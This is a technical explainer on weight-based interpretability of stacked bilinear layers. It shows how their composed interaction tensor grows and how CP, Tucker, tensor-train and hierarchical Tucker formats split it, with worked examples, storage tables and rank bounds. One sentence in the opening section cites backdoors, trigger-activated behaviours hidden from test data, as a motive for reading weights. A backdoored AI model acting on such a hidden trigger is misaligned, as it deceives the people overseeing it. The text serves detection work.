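# Tensor decompositions for interpreting stacked bilinear layers

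## What does a stack of bilinear layers compute, and what is its interaction tensor?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of parts that a person can follow. They usually run the network on many inputs and study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A less common approach is to start from the weights, the numbers fixed by training, and try to derive what the network does on every possible input. Bilinear layers suit this second approach because they only multiply and add. A stack of them computes a polynomial, whose coefficients fit into a single tensor, an array with many indices. Mathematicians have long had methods for splitting tensors into simpler pieces. Researchers apply these methods to bilinear networks in the hope that the pieces will be readable, such as a stroke detector in an image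 classifier or a rule about negation in a language model.

One reason to study the weights is that a test set only covers the inputs someone thought to include. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off and that ordinary test data never shows. The weights must encode the trigger even if nobody ever tests it.

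An ordinary network is hard to interpret from its weights because its layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately (an entrywise nonlinearity). One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. When x₂ is 2, the same change does nothing. So the weight on x₁ has no fixed effect that one could add to the effects of the other weights. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes this problem as circular. A ReLU layer multiplies the vector Wx by a mask of zeros and ones, and in general the only way to find the mask is to run the layer on the input, which is the computation one wanted to explain. A bilinear layer replaces the mask with a linear function of the input.

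### Tensors, outer products and contractions

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. The number of indices is called its order, and each index is called a mode. A vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and a 2 × 2 × 2 block of numbers has order 3.

The outer product builds a tensor out of vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the others. With a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4) it gives the matrix

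$$a\circ b=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding a third vector c = (1, −1) gives an order-3 tensor with entries a_i b_j c_k. Its slice at k = 1 is the matrix above, and its slice at k = 2 is that matrix with the signs reversed.

Contraction, by contrast, removes modes. It pairs a mode of one tensor with a mode of equal size in another, multiplies the matching entries and sums. Contracting the second mode of the matrix above with x = (1, 1) gives (3 + 4, 6 + 8) = (7, 14), which is ordinary matrix-vector multiplication. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that contracting a tensor of order N with one of order M over K pairs of modes leaves a tensor of order N + M − 2K. Contracting an order-3 tensor with a vector therefore leaves a matrix, and contracting that matrix with a vector leaves a vector. A bilinear layer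 performs these two contractions with the same vector.

### One bilinear layer

Current language models mostly use gated layers. Such a layer computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two results entry by entry and maps the product back with a third matrix. Leave out the nonlinear function and the result is a bilinear layer:

$$y=D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big),$$

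where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the input has d entries and the layer has r hidden units, L and R are r × d matrices, and D has r columns and one row per output.

Hidden unit h multiplies two sums, one over the entries of row h of L and one over row h of R. Expanding the product and collecting the weights in front of each x_i x_j gives

$$y_k=\sum_h D_{kh}\Big(\sum_i L_{hi}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j R_{hj}x_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}T_{kij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad T_{kij}=\sum_h D_{kh}L_{hi}R_{hj}.$$

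The tensor T has one output mode and two input modes, and it fully specifies what the layer computes. The three matrices also contain details that don't affect the computation. For example, reordering the hidden units changes all three matrices but not T, and doubling a row of L while halving the same row of R changes those two matrices but not T.

Now fix one output k. The numbers T_kij form a d × d matrix Q, and the output is

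$$y_k=x^{\mathsf T}Qx.$$

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls Q an interaction matrix because its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. A weighted combination of outputs, such as one class's score minus another's, also has an interaction matrix, which is the sum of the slices of T with the same weights.

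Half of the information in Q is redundant. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. A number equal to its own negative is zero, so the antisymmetric part contributes nothing, whatever the input. In plainer terms, x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, and only the sum of their two weights matters. Replacing each interaction matrix by its symmetric part is called symmetrisation, and it gives the layer the tensor

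$$T^{\mathrm{sym}}_{kij}=\tfrac12\sum_h D_{kh}\,(L_{hi}R_{hj}+R_{hi}L_{hj}).$$

After this step, two single bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their tensors are equal. There is a practical gain as well. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_m and perpendicular eigenvectors v_m, so that

$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx=\sum_m\lambda_m\,(v_m^{\mathsf T}x)^2.$$

For a single layer, a chosen output splits into squared terms that do not interact, and one can rank these terms by the size of their eigenvalues. The terms and their ranking provide most of what is needed to interpret that output.

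This analysis would matter little if bilinear layers performed badly. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of roughly 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, and varied only the type of layer. With the same number of passes over the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models (lower is better). SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU. Removing the nonlinearity therefore raised the loss only slightly in these experiments, though the models were small and the corpus was easy.

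### What Sharkey proposed in 2023

Sharkey proposed using this tensor for interpretability, in a note that wrote the layer as a third-order tensor. If the input is a sum of features (directions that each stand for something) with strengths a_i, the layer's output is a sum over pairs of features, each pair weighted by a_i a_j. Each pair can therefore be studied separately and the results added up, which a ReLU layer does not allow. Sharkey hoped that this would reduce the task from listing a possibly exponential number of features to understanding how a layer builds them from a smaller set.

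In the note, Sharkey also fitted bilinear layers into a framework that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021 for transformers made only of attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. Sharkey derived the full expression for a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer. The bilinear part has four kinds of term, because each of its two input sides can receive the token embeddings directly or through an attention head. To study the tensor, Sharkey suggested looking at its largest coefficients, applying a higher-order version of the singular value decomposition, and searching for the features that one side of the product changes most.

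The note reports no experiments and leaves the expressions for two or more layers "as lengthy exercises for the reader". Its argument about pairs doesn't carry over unchanged to a stack, because a second bilinear layer multiplies outputs that are already sums over pairs, and features then interact four at a time.

### Two layers, then many

The composition itself is short. Let T⁽¹⁾ be the tensor of the first layer and T⁽²⁾ that of the second, leaving aside residual connections and normalisation. The first layer's output m is the sum of T⁽¹⁾_mij x_i x_j over i and j. The second layer multiplies pairs of these outputs, and each output in a pair needs its own two copies of x:

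$$z_k=\sum_{i,j,p,q}C_{kijpq}\;x_ix_jx_px_q,\qquad C_{kijpq}=\sum_{m,n}T^{(2)}_{kmn}\,T^{(1)}_{mij}\,T^{(1)}_{npq}.$$

C is the composed interaction tensor of the two layers. It has order 5, with one output mode and four input modes, and the first layer's tensor appears in it twice. Each entry is the weight on a product of four inputs.

Each added layer doubles the number of copies of the input x, so a stack of L layers takes 2^L copies (L without subscripts is the number of layers; with subscripts, it is an entry of the left matrix). The stack's composed tensor has order 2^L + 1, and the stack computes a polynomial of degree 2^L. A stack of any depth can be described this way, because a polynomial of polynomials is also a polynomial. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives this closure under composition as a main reason to prefer polynomials for interpretability.

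A network with two inputs, two hidden values and one output is small enough to do by hand. Let the first layer have

$$L^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad D^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first hidden value is y₁ = x₁x₂. The second is y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². Their interaction matrices, before and after symmetrisation, are

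$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second matrix the off-diagonal −1 and 1 cancel, just as the x₁x₂ terms cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. Let the second layer square each hidden value and add the squares with weights 4 and 1, which means that L⁽²⁾ and R⁽²⁾ are identity matrices and D⁽²⁾ = (4 1). Then

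$$z=4x_1^2x_2^2+(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=x_1^4+2x_1^2x_2^2+x_2^4=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2.$$

The output depends only on the length of the input vector. This can be seen by composing the two layers, but not from either layer's weights alone.

Because there is only one output, we can drop the output index, which leaves a composed tensor with 2⁴ = 16 entries. Eight entries are zero. The other eight are C₁₁₁₁ = C₂₂₂₂ = 1, C₁₁₂₂ = C₂₂₁₁ = −1, and C₁₂₁₂ = C₁₂₂₁ = C₂₁₁₂ = C₂₁₂₁ = 1. Six of these multiply x₁²x₂², and they add up to its coefficient in the polynomial, 2.

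Two networks that compute the same function can have different composed tensors. A second network could compute the single hidden value x₁² + x₂² and square it, which gives the same function as the first. Its composed tensor has the value 1 at positions 1111, 1122, 2211 and 2222 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two tensors entry by entry and summing gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular as vectors, even though every layer in both networks is symmetric. They become equal only after averaging over all 24 orderings of the four input modes, which makes each of the six entries that belong to x₁²x₂² equal to 1/3. This full averaging is impractical for a deep stack. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it would require writing out the whole tensor and would destroy its layered structure, so they symmetrise one layer at a time instead. Networks with equal composed tensors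 therefore compute the same function, but networks whose tensors still differ after layer-by-layer symmetrisation may also do so.

### Why the input needs a constant

Every term in the example has degree four. In any stack of L layers built this way, each term multiplies exactly 2^L inputs. Doubling the input to a two-layer stack therefore multiplies its output by 16, and reversing the sign of every input leaves the output of any such stack unchanged. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) argues that allowing only one degree harms generalisation, because many real problems depend on terms of lower degree.

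The repair is to append a constant 1 to the input, replacing x by (1, x). A product of 1 with x₁ is a linear term and a product of 1 with itself is a constant. Take a unit that computes (x₁ + 2)(x₂ − 3) = x₁x₂ − 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. Over the extended input (1, x₁, x₂) its symmetric interaction matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-6&-\tfrac32&1\\-\tfrac32&0&\tfrac12\\1&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The corner entry is the constant, the rest of the first row and column contain the linear coefficients, each halved, and the remaining block contains the coefficients for products of the actual inputs. The numbers 2 and −3 are biases. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) absorbs biases this way, by adding one column to each weight matrix, and the rest of the analysis is unchanged.

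A bias has a different role here from the one it has in an ordinary layer, where it only shifts a value. If the two sides of the product have biases b and c, the product expands into

$$(Lx+b)\odot(Rx+c)=(Lx)\odot(Rx)+\big(c\odot Lx+b\odot Rx\big)+b\odot c,$$

whose parts Pearce and colleagues call interaction, linear and constant. In a stack, later layers need the constant too. The designer can append it again at every layer, or one hidden unit can pass it on, since 1 × 1 = 1. An L-layer stack can then compute terms of every degree up to 2^L. A quadratic term in a two-layer network, for example, sits in entries of the composed tensor where two of the four input modes point at the constant.

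How much the lack of biases matters seems to depend on the task. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their single-layer image models and language models and saw no harm. The exception was an artificial task in which a classifier had to decide whether a handwritten digit closely resembled a hidden target image or that image's negative. This decision needs a threshold, which is a constant. Without biases, the model relied on quadratic patterns in the training data that did not generalise. They add that even when a model has biases, training often fails to use the extra freedom they provide.

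### How large the tensor is

Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers. Its width was 256, which is tiny by current standards. The sizes below are for stacks of that width, with 256 values in every mode and the extra constant ignored. The last column assumes each layer has 256 hidden units and stores three 256 × 256 matrices.

| Layers | Order of the composed tensor | Degree of the polynomial | Entries in the tensor | Stored weights |
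|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 196,608 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 393,216 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 589,824 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ | 786,432 |

At four bytes per number, the two-layer tensor would take about 4.4 terabytes, which is awkward but possible, and the three-layer tensor about 19 billion terabytes. Each added layer roughly squares the number of entries but adds only 196,608 stored weights.

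The order of the inputs in a product does not matter, so many entries of the three-layer tensor belong to the same term of the polynomial. Counting each term once still leaves about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ separate coefficients across the 256 outputs.

Fewer than 600,000 stored numbers determine all of those coefficients, so the tensor is far from arbitrary. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show more generally that the tensor's order grows exponentially with the number of layers while the number of stored coefficients grows only linearly, because the stack is a tree of small tensors in which every copy of a layer shares the same weights.

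## How do CP, Tucker, tensor-train and hierarchical Tucker split the tensor?

The weights of a trained stack store its composed tensor compactly. CP, Tucker, the tensor train and hierarchical Tucker are the four standard formats for writing the same tensor with few numbers. Each builds a large tensor out of small ones and has its own definition of rank, which determines how small the pieces can be. Grasedyck, Kressner and Tobler (2013), in *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques*, note that all these formats reduce to the singular value decomposition (SVD) for a matrix but differ significantly for tensors of order three or higher. The SVD writes a matrix as a weighted sum of outer products, where the vectors on each side are perpendicular to one another. The number of terms is the rank of the matrix, and keeping only the terms with the largest weights gives the closest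 matrix of lower rank.

### Matricisation and a running example

*Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) presents CP and Tucker as two extensions of the SVD to higher orders. To use matrix ranks on a tensor, one first matricises it, which means turning it into a matrix by grouping some modes into rows and the others into columns. The survey's example is a 3 × 4 × 2 tensor, which becomes a 3 × 8, a 4 × 6 or a 2 × 12 matrix, depending on which mode supplies the rows. With four modes, one can also put two in the rows and two in the columns.

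The rank of each of these matrices is the smallest bond dimension that any format can use to join its row modes to its column modes through a single bond. A bond is an index that two parts of a tensor share and that is summed over. If the bond takes R values, the matricisation is a matrix with R columns times a matrix with R rows, so its rank is at most R. Conversely, the SVD of the matricisation gives a split whose bond dimension equals the rank.

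The function (x₁² + … + x_r²)² will serve as an example for all four formats. A two-layer stack can compute it as follows. The first layer has r hidden units, each of which squares one input, and it adds the squares into a single value. The second layer squares that value. Without the output mode, the composed tensor is

$$C_{ijlm}=\delta_{ij}\,\delta_{lm},$$

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. One copy of the first layer takes modes i and j, and the other copy takes l and m. (For r = 2 this is the second of the two networks compared in the previous section.) If one feeds four different vectors u, v, w and t into the four modes, the tensor returns (u·v)(w·t). The network itself always supplies the same x four times, but a decomposition of the tensor has to be right for any four vectors.

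Here are two matricisations for r = 2. The left one has rows ij and columns lm, and the right one has rows il and columns jm, each in the order 11, 12, 21, 22:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix is the outer product of (1, 0, 0, 1) with itself and has rank 1. The right matrix is the identity and has rank 4. For general r the ranks are 1 and r², although both matrices contain the same entries.

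### CP: a sum of products

CP writes a tensor as a sum of outer products of vectors. Kolda and Bader trace the idea to Hitchcock in 1927. It became popular in 1970, when psychometricians reintroduced it under the names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, which give CP its initials. For a stack with n = 2^L copies of the input, the tensor and the function it computes are

$$C_{k i_1\cdots i_n}=\sum_{h=1}^{R}w_{kh}\,a^{(1)}_{hi_1}\cdots a^{(n)}_{hi_n},\qquad z_k=\sum_{h=1}^{R}w_{kh}\prod_{s=1}^{n}\big(a^{(s)}_h\cdot x\big).$$

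A component consists of n directions in the input space and one direction in the output space. Its contribution is the output direction scaled by the product of the input's projections onto the n input directions. In a two-layer image classifier, for example, one component might multiply the responses of four stroke detectors and add the result to the score for the digit 8. If any response is zero, the component contributes nothing.

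The CP rank is the smallest number of terms R that reproduces the tensor exactly. With d inputs, K outputs and n copies of the input, storing the R terms takes R(nd + K) numbers, which grows only linearly with n.

As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, the previous section's formula for a single bilinear layer, T_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj, is already a CP decomposition, with one term per hidden unit. The vectors of term h are column h of D, row h of L and row h of R. The CP rank is therefore the smallest number of hidden units with which a layer can have the tensor T. Each hidden unit performs one multiplication, so the CP rank is also the smallest number of multiplications such a layer needs. Strassen's fast matrix multiplication, which Kolda and Bader mention, uses the same link between terms and multiplications. It multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of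 eight, using a seven-term CP decomposition of a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor.

The CP rank belongs to the tensor and can exceed what the function requires. Kolda and Bader give a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with the slices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has CP rank 3 over the real numbers and 2 over the complex numbers. Read as a bilinear layer, the first slice computes x₁² + x₂². The second is antisymmetric, so its output is always zero. Two hidden units are enough for this function even though the tensor has rank 3, so it makes sense to symmetrise a layer before asking about its rank.

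Multiplying out the weights of the composed tensor gives a CP decomposition with one term for each choice of a hidden unit in the second layer and one in each copy of the first. In the running example this gives r² terms, one for each product x_a²x_b², so with r = 10 CP splits one squared sum into 100 components. No shorter CP decomposition exists, because each term contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 to every matricisation, and the identity matrix above has rank r².

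Full symmetrisation can reduce this number slightly. For r = 2, three terms are enough instead of four:

$$(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2=\tfrac89\Big[x_1^4+\big(\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2\big)^4+\big(\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2\big)^4\Big].$$

These three components point 60 degrees apart. The first lies along the x₁ axis, like the hidden unit that squares x₁, but the other two don't correspond to any hidden unit.

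CP is also awkward to compute. Tarasov and colleagues note that finding the CP rank is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist either. For example, x₁³x₂ can be approximated by the two-term expression 25[(x₁ + 0.01x₂)⁴ − x₁⁴], which equals x₁³x₂ + 0.015x₁²x₂² plus two much smaller terms. Shrinking 0.01 and raising 25 to match brings the expression arbitrarily close to x₁³x₂ but never equal to it, and the weights grow without limit. The two components are then nearly identical detectors with huge opposite weights, and they mean little separately.

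### Tucker: a shared subspace and a core

A Tucker decomposition first selects a few directions for each mode and then lists a weight for every combination of them:

$$C_{k i_1\cdots i_n}=\sum_{c,b_1,\dots,b_n}G_{c\,b_1\cdots b_n}\,V_{kc}\,U^{(1)}_{i_1b_1}\cdots U^{(n)}_{i_nb_n}.$$

The columns of each U are input directions, the columns of V are output directions, and G is the core. The multilinear rank is a list containing, for each mode, the rank of the matricisation with that mode in the rows and all the others in the columns.

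If every layer of the stack is symmetric, Tucker can use the same matrix U for every input mode. Swapping the two inputs of any layer then leaves the tensor unchanged, and a series of these swaps can move any input mode to any position. The network depends on x only through Uᵀx, so changing x in a direction perpendicular to every column of U does not change the output. Tucker therefore identifies the part of the input space that the stack uses. The core holds the interactions within that part, which can be as dense as the original tensor.

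CP is the special case of Tucker in which the core is zero except where all its indices are equal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also write a bilinear layer this way, using an r × r × r core to join D, L and R.

The number of entries Tucker stores is the product of the core's sizes plus the entries of the matrices. If the stack uses only ten input directions, the core has 10⁴ entries per output for two layers, 10⁸ for three and 10¹⁶ for four. *Low-rank tensor methods for model order reduction* (2015) also finds that Tucker storage grows exponentially with the number of modes unless the core has further structure.

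In the running example, every mode has rank r because the output depends on every input direction. The core is then an r × r × r × r tensor, as large as the original tensor. Tucker helps only if the output depends on fewer directions than the input has entries.

Unlike CP, Tucker has a reliable approximation method, the higher-order SVD, which Sharkey suggested for single layers. It uses the leading singular vectors of each one-mode matricisation as the columns of Tucker's factor matrices. Grasedyck and colleagues report that, for a tensor of order N, its error is at most √N times the smallest error possible at the same ranks.

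### Tensor train: a chain through the input copies

The tensor train avoids the large core by arranging the modes in a line. Each entry of the tensor is a product of matrices, one for each mode:

$$C_{i_1i_2\cdots i_N}=G_1(i_1)\,G_2(i_2)\cdots G_N(i_N).$$

Here G_μ(i) is a matrix with R_{μ−1} rows and R_μ columns, and R₀ = R_N = 1, so the product is a single number. Physicists used this construction for quantum systems, under the name matrix product state, before numerical analysts adopted it.

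The rank is again a list, where R_μ is the rank of the matricisation with the first μ modes in the rows and the rest in the columns. Storage is the sum of R_{μ−1}I_μR_μ over the modes, where I_μ is the size of mode μ. With equal sizes d and equal ranks R, this is about NdR², which grows linearly with the order N.

For a stack with one output, inserting x into every mode turns each tensor-train core into a matrix A_μ(x) whose entries are linear in x, and the output is the product A₁(x)A₂(x)⋯A_n(x). Computing this product from left to right means multiplying a short row vector by another matrix for each copy of x. A component is one entry of that vector, a partial result that depends on the copies of x used so far. With several outputs, the output mode can go at one end of the chain.

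In the running example, ordering the indices as i, j, l, m gives ranks r, 1 and r. A₁(x) is x as a row and A₂(x) is x as a column, so their product is x₁² + … + x_r². Only this number passes through the middle bond, and the last two cores multiply it by the same sum.

In the order i, l, j, m, the ranks are r, r² and r. Suppose the four vectors differ, so that the correct answer is (u·v)(w·t). The first two cores receive u and w, which belong to different factors. Neither factor can be summed until v and t enter the chain, so the middle bond has to carry all r² products u_aw_b. Both chains are exact, but when r = 10 the middle bond is 100 in this order and 1 in the other.

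### Hierarchical Tucker: a tree that merges pairs

Hierarchical Tucker merges groups of modes step by step. One chooses a binary tree whose leaves are the modes and places a small third-order tensor B at each interior node. With x in every mode, a node combines the vectors y′ and y″ from its two children into

$$y_a=\sum_{b,c}B_{abc}\,y'_b\,y''_c.$$

In hierarchical Tucker, the leaves of the tree compute linear functions of x, and the root computes the output. A component is an intermediate quantity that depends on the copies of the input below one node. The rank has one entry per node, equal to the rank of the matricisation that separates the modes below that node from all the others.

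A binary tree over N modes has N leaves and N − 1 interior nodes, so storage grows linearly with N, as *Low-rank approximate inverse for preconditioning tensor-structured linear systems* (2013) explains. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) gives the storage as order NdR + NR³, where R is the largest rank.

The other formats whose ranks are based on matricisation also correspond to trees. *Higher-order principal component analysis for the approximation of tensors* (2017) describes Tucker as a tree with all leaves directly under the root, and the tensor train as a tree that adds one mode at a time.

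A bilinear layer has the same formula as a node, with the layer's tensor T as B and the same vector as both y′ and y″. Unfolding a three-layer stack therefore gives a hierarchical Tucker tree over eight copies of the input. Four copies of the first layer's tensor merge the eight inputs into four vectors, two copies of the second layer's tensor merge those into two, and the third layer's tensor is at the root. The tree has seven interior nodes in total. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) uses a tree of the same shape, balanced over eight modes, as its example. Each leaf of the stack's tree contains the identity matrix, or the embedding matrix in models that first map the input to a hidden space, such as the χ-net of Dooms and colleagues. The root has one extra mode for the outputs.

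The stack differs from a general hierarchical Tucker decomposition in two ways, both of which reduce storage. A general decomposition can have seven different interior tensors, which at width 256 would hold about 117 million numbers. In the stack, all nodes at the same level use the same tensor, so there are only three tensors and about 50 million numbers. Each tensor is also stored as a CP decomposition with 256 terms, one per hidden unit, which reduces the total to the 589,824 weights in the previous section's table.

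Each layer's output width is an upper bound on the rank at the corresponding nodes. The rank can be lower, for instance when two hidden values are proportional to each other or when later layers don't use one of them. Hierarchical Tucker also has an SVD-based method for removing the unneeded dimensions, and its error is at most √(2N − 3) times the smallest error possible at the chosen ranks. Dooms and colleagues based their ODT algorithm on this method.

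### Rank and the network's wiring

To compare the formats by size, suppose the input has 256 entries and only the first r = 10 affect the output. The table shows how many numbers each format needs to store the running example exactly, with one output and without sharing identical pieces.

| Format | Ranks | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | – | 4,294,967,296 |
| CP | 100 terms | 102,400 |
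| Tucker | 10 in every mode | 20,240 |
| Tensor train, order i, j, l, m | 10, 1, 10 | 10,240 |
| Tensor train, order i, l, j, m | 10, 100, 10 | 517,120 |
| Hierarchical Tucker, pairs ij and lm | 10 at the leaves, 1 above | 10,441 |
| Hierarchical Tucker, pairs il and jm | 10 at the leaves, 100 above | 40,240 |

The two tensor trains contain the same information, but one is about fifty times as large as the other. The smaller one follows the structure of the network, in which one copy of the first layer combines i with j and the other combines l with m. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* notes that each tree describes a different interaction between the modes and so compresses differently. For most tensors one has to search for a good tree, but the architecture of stacked bilinear layers provides one whose ranks never exceed the layer widths.

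A chain can only partly follow this wiring. In a three-layer stack, the first layer combines input copies 3 and 4, but cutting the chain after the third of the eight copies separates them. This cut crosses two bonds of the tree, so the chain's bond dimension there can be as large as the product of the two bonds' dimensions. The next section covers how these products accumulate with depth.

Grouping the modes to match the network's wiring doesn't always give the smallest rank. A wider network can compute the same function by outputting all r² products x_ax_b separately in its first layer and summing their squares in its second. Its composed tensor is δ_il δ_jm. Grouping the modes as this network does gives a middle bond of r², while grouping them as il and jm gives a bond of 1, the reverse of the earlier result. Matching the wiring guarantees only that each bond is no larger than the corresponding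 layer, so a bond can be larger than necessary if the layer is too.

Averaging over all orderings of the input modes would remove the dependence on wiring, but it would also remove the low rank. The example's fully symmetrised tensor has a middle rank of r(r + 1)/2 for every ordering, which is 55 when r = 10. A middle bond of 1 therefore depends on how a particular network computes the function.

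### Compressing single weight matrices is a different use

Researchers have mainly used tensor networks to compress neural networks, usually by splitting one weight matrix at a time. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) describes writing each row index and column index of the matrix as several digits, then pairing each row digit with a column digit. Each pair becomes a mode of a tensor, which repeated SVDs then split into a tensor train. The method leaves ReLU and other nonlinear functions between the layers in place, so it works for ordinary networks.

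A tensor train can have far fewer parameters than the original matrix. Tarasov and colleagues work through one matrix of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which is 14,336 × 4,096 and has 58.7 million entries. They factor 14,336 as 8 × 14 × 16 × 8 and 4,096 as 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, which gives a train of four cores. With bond dimension 64, these cores hold about one million numbers. This count doesn't establish that a train of that size would approximate the trained matrix well.

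Tarasov and colleagues distinguish "imposed" tensorisation, where someone chooses the modes by reshaping (for example, by splitting a row number into digits), from "mode-specific" tensorisation, where the modes already have a meaning. The composed tensor of a bilinear stack is mode-specific because each input mode is one copy of the whole input.

The ranks also mean different things. Hamreras and colleagues warn that the bond dimensions of a reshaped matrix are not directly related to its ordinary rank. The running example, written as a matrix with rows il and columns jm, is an identity matrix of full rank r², yet a train that pairs i with j and l with m has a bond dimension of 1. Conversely, a matrix of rank 1 can have a bond dimension of r² after the same reshaping.

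Hamreras and colleagues, all affiliated with the company Multiverse Computing, argue that the bonds inside a reshaped layer carry features and could help interpretability. Those bonds depend on how the neurons are numbered. In a bilinear stack, renumbering a layer's hidden units leaves the composed tensor unchanged, but it can change the bond dimensions of every reshaped matrix in that layer.

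## How fast does rank grow when layers are composed?

Each layer added to a bilinear stack can square the CP rank of the composed tensor. With 256 hidden units per layer, the number of terms can reach 65,536 for two layers and about 4.3 billion for three. The ranks of the other formats grow far more slowly, and the bond dimensions of the tree that matches the network's wiring do not grow.

### An upper bound on the CP rank

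Hidden unit a of the first layer multiplies two linear functions of the input. Let u_a be row a of L⁽¹⁾ and v_a row a of R⁽¹⁾, so that the unit computes (u_a·x)(v_a·x). Every hidden unit of the second layer multiplies two weighted sums of these products. Expanding the result and collecting equal products gives

$$z_k=\sum_{a,b=1}^{r}w_{kab}\,(u_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)(u_b\cdot x)(v_b\cdot x),\qquad w_{kab}=\sum_h D^{(2)}_{kh}\,(L^{(2)}D^{(1)})_{ha}\,(R^{(2)}D^{(1)})_{hb}.$$

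This is a CP decomposition with one term for each pair of first-layer hidden units, so the CP rank is at most r². The number of second-layer hidden units does not affect this bound, because those units all combine the same r² products and only change the weights w.

A third layer multiplies two sums of these r² products, which gives at most r⁴ terms. Each further layer squares this bound, so L layers give at most r^(2^(L−1)) terms. The exponent is the number of copies of the first layer in the unfolded tree. The table shows the bound for 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 256 hidden units per layer.

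| Layers | CP terms, at most | Numbers needed to write them out | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 196,608 | 196,608 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8.4 × 10⁷ | 393,216 |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹² | 589,824 |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10²² | 786,432 |

For three layers, the CP decomposition is about 17 million times as large as the weights.

Even so, composition keeps the rank far below that of an arbitrary tensor. The two-layer tensor has 1.1 × 10¹² entries and each CP term has 1,276 free parameters, so almost all tensors of that size need at least 860 million terms.

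A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, raises the bound. With a constant 1 appended to the input, copying each input x_i takes one extra hidden unit, which computes 1 × x_i, and copying the constant takes another. A first layer with 256 inputs and 256 hidden units then counts as 513 units, and the two-layer bound becomes 513² = 263,169.

### A lower bound for almost all weights

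Whether a network needs all r² terms depends on the weights w. To see this, take the tensor of one output k and matricise it so that the modes of u_a and u_b supply the rows and the modes of v_a and v_b supply the columns. This puts the left input of every first-layer product in the rows and the right input in the columns. The matrix is

$$M_k=\sum_{a,b}w_{kab}\,(u_a\circ u_b)(v_a\circ v_b)^{\mathsf T},$$

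with each outer product written out as a vector of d² entries. Suppose that the rows of L⁽¹⁾ are linearly independent and that the rows of R⁽¹⁾ are too, which requires r ≤ d. Then the r² vectors u_a∘u_b are also independent, as are the vectors v_a∘v_b, and the rank of M_k is the number of pairs whose weight w_kab is not zero. The CP rank can't be lower than the rank of any matricisation, so for this output the CP rank is exactly the number of nonzero weights.

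The two small networks of the first section, which both compute (x₁² + x₂²)², have different CP ranks by this rule. In the first network, the hidden values are x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and the second layer squares each of them. It never multiplies one by the other, so two of the four weights are zero and the CP rank is 2:

$$4\,(x_1)(x_2)(x_1)(x_2)+(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

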